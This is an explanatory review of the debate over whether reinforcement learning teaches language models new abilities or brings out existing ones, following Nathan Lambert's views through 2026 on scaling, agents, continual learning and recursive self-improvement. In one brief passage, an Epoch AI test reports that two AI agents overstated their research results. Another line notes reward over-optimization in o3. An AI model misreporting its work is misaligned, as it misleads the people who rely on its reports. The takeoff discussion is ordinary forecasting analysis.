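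They argue instead that random rewards do less damage to a model that already gets most of its training problems right. That may explain why strong models remain stable, but it does not fully explain why the scores go up, because limiting damage does not raise scores.

A third explanation is that Qwen's earlier training data included the test questions. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text, while Llama 3.1 8B managed 3.8%. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) concludes that reinforcement learning helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers. Lambert had suspected something similar, that Qwen had been trained on the same questions with different numbers.

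Memorization cannot fully explain the gains, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found gains on arithmetic problems they had generated themselves. They compared saved versions of OLMo 2 from before and after the start of mid-training, a stage of training on selected, task-focused data. Both versions learned from the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. Chance played a large part, since the best of the later version's 16 runs went from 13.5% to 80%.

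Mao and colleagues also trained two saved versions with 3.5% accuracy on true rewards, and one reached 8.5% in its best run while the other reached 55%. The second had evidently already learned something useful that its initial score did not reflect.

Researchers still disagree about how random rewards raise scores, but the evidence that training brings out existing abilities does not depend on the mechanism. A reward assigned by coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so whatever the models needed for their higher scores must have come from earlier training. This is weaker evidence about true rewards, which can favor a correct approach even when it is rare.

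### Lambert's reply

Lambert accepted that the random-reward results were "strong endorsements" of the elicitation theory, and he thought the theory explained most of what reinforcement learning did until o3. He made an exception for o3 because he could not see how anyone would write examples of the way it searched the web. He thought the academic experiments were too small to show what the method could do.

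He guessed that post-training had used 1 to 3% of o1's total computation and 10 to 30% of o3's, probably toward the lower end. He wrote that he had no substantiated evidence for these numbers. OpenAI had shown a tenfold increase between the two models, which matches the ratio between his guesses but doesn't establish either share.

The figure for R1-Zero is firmer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put its reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. That share is slightly above Lambert's range for o1 and well below his range for o3.

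Lambert quoted Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, to argue that more computation would bring new behavior. Douglas pointed to DeepMind's programs for Go and chess, which learned from rewards to play better than any human. He saw nothing in the algorithm that would prevent the same result in language models, given enough computation and a clean reward.

Yue and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt the comparison. A Go program can start from random moves and still win some games, but a language model producing random tokens would practically never reach a correct answer. Training therefore has to start from a base model, and most attempts resemble what that model would already write. New approaches rarely appear, so training can rarely reinforce them. Yue and colleagues thought better exploration, or tasks with several rounds of feedback, might change this.

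Douglas also treated the amount of computation as a decent proxy for how much a model learns, which is doubtful for reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model gets a correct answer for every token, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether its final answer was right. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

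### What larger experiments found

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying what happens as reinforcement learning continues. They found that accuracy on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + (A-R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the accuracy before training, C is the computation spent so far, and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B is the steepness of the climb.

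For example, a model that starts at 30%, with a ceiling of 61% and a B of 1, would reach 45.5% at C_mid. Ten times as much computation would bring it to about 58%, and another tenfold increase would add only 2.5 points.

The curve is useful because researchers can fit it early in a run. For their longest run, on an 8B model, Khatri and colleagues used the first 50,000 GPU-hours to predict the next 50,000, and the results closely followed the prediction. They could also compare training recipes without running each one to the end. Many popular adjustments changed only how fast a model approached its ceiling, but some changed the ceiling. For example, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%.

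This only partly supports Lambert's reply. The ceiling depended on the training method, so a disappointing result from a small academic run may reflect a poor method instead of a limit of the base model. But for one model and one set of problems, more computation eventually improved accuracy very little. The experiment also measured average accuracy, which can rise without the model solving anything it could not solve before.

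Lambert was more cautious in Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (October 2025) than he had been in May. He wrote that a run often makes about 80% of its gain in the first few steps, and that for now the scaling curves were best seen as a way to "extract the maximum performance from a given base model". That wording is close to the view that training brings out abilities the base model already has. He also noted that the experiments had left out several things, including harder data, the choice of base model, and very long tasks.

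Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, examined the choice of base model. The team, which included Pavel Izmailov, worked with chess because they could control everything a model had seen and check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and then used RLVR on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it played the whole solution correctly. For the part of training before the curve flattens, they found

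$$R = f(L)+g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}}-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

L is the model's error at predicting moves after pretraining, N its number of parameters and T the number of tokens it was trained on. C_RL is the amount of computation used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref a fixed reference amount. According to the first term, a better pretrained model performs better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. According to the second, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves performance by a fixed amount, which is larger for models with more pretraining. A 1B language model trained on mathematics showed a similar pattern.

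The results give some support to both views. The pretrained model largely determined the outcome, as the elicitation theory predicts. But the best share of the budget to give reinforcement learning rose as the budget grew, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. This fits Lambert's view that laboratories had been doing too little reinforcement learning to see its full effect.

Shen and colleagues also found that on easy puzzles, the training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Success within 16 attempts therefore stayed nearly flat for the larger models, even as success on the first attempt kept rising.

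The researchers describe these correct moves as nearly absent before the training. But a move with a 4% probability has a 99.5% chance of appearing at least once in 128 attempts, so a pass@k test would count it as something the model could already do. In such cases, "adding" and "bringing out" an ability describe the same change. The distinction matters more for long solutions that require several unlikely steps. If a solution needs five independent steps with a 4% chance each, the model will find it about once in 10 million attempts. Training that makes every step likely has in practice given the model a new ability.

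### The growth in computation since then

Laboratories have meanwhile shifted computation toward post-training and reinforcement learning, as Lambert wanted. In a November 2026 talk at Cornell, he showed a SemiAnalysis estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined computation. In that estimate, the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while the share for pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The figures for the later quarters are projections.

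These percentages cannot be used to confirm or refute his guesses about o1 and o3, because those guesses were about training single models, while a company's total covers many models and includes serving customers. Lambert also pointed out that some of the computation for reinforcement learning goes to running language models that grade the answers and systems that monitor the training, rather than to updating the model.

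AI models have also begun to solve open mathematical problems. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). The model could not have memorized the proof, because none existed. But such results do not show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the newer systems also have stronger base models and use far more computation on each problem. To separate these causes, a laboratory would have to give the base model the same problem, tools and number of attempts.

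## Whether more reinforcement learning leads to general agents

Most of these experiments trained a model on one self-contained problem at a time, such as an equation or a chess puzzle. An agent may have to search the web, run code and change its plan hundreds of times before anyone can tell whether its work is good. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (Interconnects, June 2025), Lambert asked whether reinforcement learning could train models for such work.

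He saw three routes. Developers could continue with RLVR as it was, adding data and subjects, and he expected steady gains from this. They could train on tasks whose reward arrives only after hours or days, such as scientific experiments, but he was slightly pessimistic about this. Or they could try to build models capable of continual learning, whose weights keep updating from use after release. He thought that would take an unexpected scientific breakthrough, so he did not try to predict when it would come.

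### Rewards that arrive after hours

Lambert estimated that a training attempt in mathematics or code takes 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. For the long tasks that people were discussing, his estimate was 1 million to 100 million tokens, spread over many calls to the model and many interactions with its environment. The model would have to learn about all of them from a single reward at the end.

This makes credit assignment, working out which steps earned the reward, much harder. GRPO already needs many attempts at each task to average out its errors. At 50,000 tokens per attempt, 64 attempts take 3.2 million tokens. At 10 million tokens per attempt, they take 640 million, and the model still receives only 64 rewards. Success may also be rare at first. If 1% of attempts succeed, every attempt will fail in about 85% of groups of 16, and the model will learn nothing from those groups.

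Long attempts also produce stale data. PPO and GRPO were designed to learn from the current policy's answers. But long tasks finish at very different times, and waiting for the slowest leaves expensive chips idle. If developers update the policy every 10 minutes instead of waiting, a 90-minute attempt will be nine updates out of date when it ends. Lambert thought the algorithms would have to become stable enough to learn from a store of older attempts, known as a replay buffer.

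Lambert also expected more over-optimization, which o3 had already shown. Longer attempts contain more intermediate steps that training can change in hard-to-detect ways.

Lambert based his argument for optimism on recent results in mathematics and code. Rewarding only the final result had worked better at scale than process rewards, which many researchers had expected progress to depend on. The same might be true of long tasks. Reinforcement learning is also easier than pretraining to spread over several data centers, because the machines need to exchange updates less often.

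Against this, Lambert pointed to robotics, where training an entire system with reinforcement learning was not the leading method for complex problems. Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of practice. Language models see many similar mathematics problems, often several times, and simulated robots practice in parallel, but a real experiment that takes a week can be repeated far less often.

Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports, looked like a counterexample because it used millions of tokens per query and OpenAI said it was trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI said the training used "real-world tasks requiring browser and Python tool use" and the same methods as o1. From this, Lambert inferred that OpenAI had trained the separate skills needed to write a report, then combined them through prompting and longer running times. That is possible, but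 OpenAI's description would fit training on whole reports just as well.

A research report has no single correct answer to check it against, so people have to judge which version is more useful. Even in programming, they may prefer one working solution to another. Lambert therefore thought training was more likely to return to using human preferences than to push further into long tasks with verifiable rewards.

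### What an agent would have to learn

A week earlier, in Interconnects' *A taxonomy for next-generation reasoning models*, Lambert had divided reasoning into four abilities. Skills are the ability to solve self-contained problems, and calibration is matching effort to a problem's difficulty. Strategy is choosing the right overall approach, and abstraction is breaking that approach into pieces the model can handle.

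RLVR had already given models strong skills, but the models were poorly calibrated. They wrote long chains of thought for easy questions, and users had to set the amount of reasoning themselves. In November 2026 Lambert still listed reasoning efficiency among neglected research questions.

Strategy and abstraction together make up what researchers call planning. Lambert found o3 excellent at finding a fact that appeared on perhaps one web page, but poor at comparing everything available on a subject. A model also has to divide a task into pieces of the right size, because it makes no progress if they are too big and runs out of time if they are too small. For a task lasting several days, he thought a model would need to find pieces it could solve in a minute or two each.

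Lambert did not expect planning to emerge from training on hard, many-step tasks alone. He thought developers would first have to collect good examples of plans for the model to imitate, and reinforcement learning could then refine the behavior. He thought better planning would take models from tasks of about one hour to tasks of four hours or more, starting in 2026. He called training on whole long tasks with sparse rewards "the final goal", so he still wanted developers to try the approach he was pessimistic about the following week.

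### Long tasks in late 2026

By November 2026, hour-long attempts had become part of ordinary training. Lambert showed his Cornell audience a chart from Microsoft AI that covered a million attempts from one day of a production run.

| Type of task | Median time | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
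| Competitive coding | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

Lambert estimated that the longest types probably used millions of tokens per attempt, the range he had doubted in June 2025. He also noted that Microsoft AI was not at the frontier, so the leading laboratories may well run longer tasks. His pessimism about long tasks now looks too strong, at least for software. That conclusion doesn't extend to training on experiments that take days to give feedback, because the chart includes none. The chart also doesn't show whether the model got one reward at the end of each attempt or several along the way, or how much it learned.

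According to the same talk, developers rely heavily on language models to grade answers that no program can check. This partly fits Lambert's expectation that training would return to human preferences. Training did move beyond strictly verifiable rewards, but a model usually judges the answers, and it may apply a written standard instead of predicting what people would like.

Agents have also become much better at whole projects. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance jobs and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

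This supports Lambert's forecast of continued gains and counts against strong doubts that language models could handle long tasks. But the index does not show what caused the improvement. Better base models, more of the familiar RLVR, training on long tasks, better tools and more computation per project could all have contributed.

Most of the projects still fell short of the professional standard. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also tried Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own work. None of them met the standard it sets for employees, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

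### Continual learning

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it can look up notes on earlier conversations, but its mistakes do not change the model itself. Updating the weights continually is difficult because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new overwrites what it already knew. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, researchers have known about this problem for more than 35 years.

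Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued in June 2025 that models' inability to improve with feedback, as a human assistant would, was a major obstacle to useful AI. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to edit transcripts and pick out clips, and rated the models five out of ten at such jobs.

Lambert first agreed that continual learning was a "crucial missing piece", but he did not want companies to offer it. He compared it to TikTok's feed, which learns what holds a viewer's attention, and thought a far more capable system learning from private conversations would be dangerous. He preferred models that remember past chats without changing their weights, or models that learn on a person's own device.

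By August he no longer considered continual learning a bottleneck. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he argued that language models did not have to learn the way people do. They already picked up context very quickly, and ChatGPT's memory had improved. He wrote that if developers simply kept scaling their systems, they would get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free".

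That is a change from June, when he said continual learning would take a breakthrough. The two positions are compatible only if by "learning" he meant updating the weights in June and making good use of stored text in August. In March 2026 he again described continual learning as a new category of AI that might require a paradigm shift.

Later evidence gives his August argument some support. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that when Epoch AI had models play a board game ten times, Fable 5.2 and two versions of Google's Gemini 4 were the first to improve substantially. Released models have fixed weights, so these models presumably learned from text carried over between games. Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that the amount of text models can take in has grown about 30-fold a year, and it treats long context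 as one possible route to continual learning. However, playing one game ten times is a much smaller test of learning than working in a job for months.

Patel (2025) raised the same concern about reinforcement learning in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He described a whole industry building training environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel, and argued that there would be little point in training all these skills in advance if a system that learns like a person were close. Lambert's complaint about the industry was more practical. He wrote in October 2026, in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, that many of the environments on sale were poor, but that this was clearly fixable and the laboratories gained from buying them anyway.

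In November 2026 Patel still thought that missing learning abilities made models less productive. But he now expected superintelligence by 2030, as he explained in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

### Lossy self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that AI could build better AI, which would then be even better at building its successor. If this happened quickly enough, it would cause a fast takeoff, in which progress suddenly accelerates beyond human control or understanding. Lambert argued against this in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026. He expected AI to become central to its own development, but he also expected growing friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

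He listed three conditions for a runaway process. The loop must be closed, so that models keep producing new models. It must amplify itself, with each model bringing a bigger improvement than the last. And it must keep running without losing efficiency.

The last condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose the first generation of AI takes a year to build and each later one takes 75% as long as the one before. An endless series of generations would take four years in total. If friction raises the figure to 90%, the total is ten years, and progress still accelerates without limit. To prevent this, friction has to grow until AI hardly shortens the work on the next generation. Lambert argues that friction does grow, because he expects more waste and repetition as laboratories add agents and computation.

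Much of Lambert's case rests on how narrow the automated research is. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, for example, lets agents run experiments to reduce a model's prediction error. That gives them one number to improve, but a lower error does not guarantee a model people find more useful. Researchers have to balance many goals. In post-training, Lambert wrote, more than 90% of the challenge is getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without damaging other abilities. He also recalled that AutoML, software that searches for better model designs, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

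Another friction comes from running many agents in parallel. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas, and people still have to direct them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but fewer people can make good use of 30 or 40, and Lambert doubted that many could think of 300 tasks a day. He illustrated the limit with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design:

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

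Here *p* is the share of the work that gets faster, *s* is how many times faster it gets, and *S* is the speed-up of the whole job. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes about 3.6 times faster. If that 80% takes no time at all, the remaining 20% limits the speed-up to five times.

A reader commenting on Interconnects asked whether this friction was fixed or "just today's bottleneck". This is a good objection, because the limit depends on *p*. If AI could take over 95% of the work, the maximum speed-up would rise from fivefold to 20-fold. Even a fivefold speed-up would fit five years of research into one.

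Lambert also thought competition for resources would slow research, though only slightly, because people at companies have to decide which projects get computing power. But he thought companies were unlikely to let AI models spend billions of dollars' worth of computation on their own experiments with no human involvement.

None of this rules out artificial general intelligence (AGI). Lambert wrote that models could soon meet one common definition of AGI, a drop-in replacement for most remote workers. By his own definition, AGI had already arrived by August 2025. A model could do most office jobs without being able to invent the next major training method. He expected AI to automate engineering and then routine experiments, but saw no simple way to scale from there to new paradigms.

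### Arguments for a faster takeoff

By September 2026 many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic expected much faster progress. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) attributed some of this to the anxious culture of San Francisco, but he admitted that the laboratories might have seen breakthroughs he did not know about. He accepted that AI could soon make designing and testing experiments ten times faster, but he did not expect the same speedup in forming hypotheses and building intuition. A foundational breakthrough that required imagination would make him reconsider.

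Three days later he published a debate with JS Denain of Epoch AI, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*. Lambert considers Denain slightly closer to the fast scenarios, but Denain agreed that the laboratories' published measurements were not strong evidence of an imminent takeoff. The most striking was OpenAI's finding that its researchers' spending on Codex, its coding agent, had doubled every month. Denain thought this was some evidence that the researchers found Codex valuable, but noted that they might just have switched to it from ChatGPT.

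Denain also doubted that the companies were hiding a specific discovery that justified much greater alarm. He disagreed with Lambert more about what follows from weak evidence. Denain thought public progress and the basic logic of the feedback loop were already enough reason to watch it closely. He suggested that early signs might appear inside individual teams before they were visible in finished models, for example as a sharp rise in how much a pretraining team gets from the same computation.

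The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", makes a much stronger claim. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By then, a company would rather keep its automated researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

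The forecasters changed their forecast because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of their scenario.

A speed-up that large seriously challenges the view that AI research tools make little difference. It challenges Lambert less, because the frictions he describes allow a large gain that later levels off. Testing his view would require knowing whether the speed-up keeps growing as the models improve. Outsiders also cannot fully check the estimate. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

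*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's more direct test of the ability to invent new methods. Epoch AI asked AI agents to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in GPU time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results.

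This fits Lambert's view that AI speeds up experiments more than it produces the ideas behind them. But it is only one test with one target, a human success that many human researchers would probably also fail to match on the same budget. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence about the ability to invent one. Models' research abilities may also change quickly, and METR's November assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that they are becoming harder to measure.

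In October 2026 Lambert thought AI could take over pretraining research within two or three years, at least the work of choosing designs and data for the current kind of model. He also expected models to become superhuman at engineering large GPU systems. But he did not think this would make the models "dramatically different in nature", and he was unsure whether they would gain economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding.
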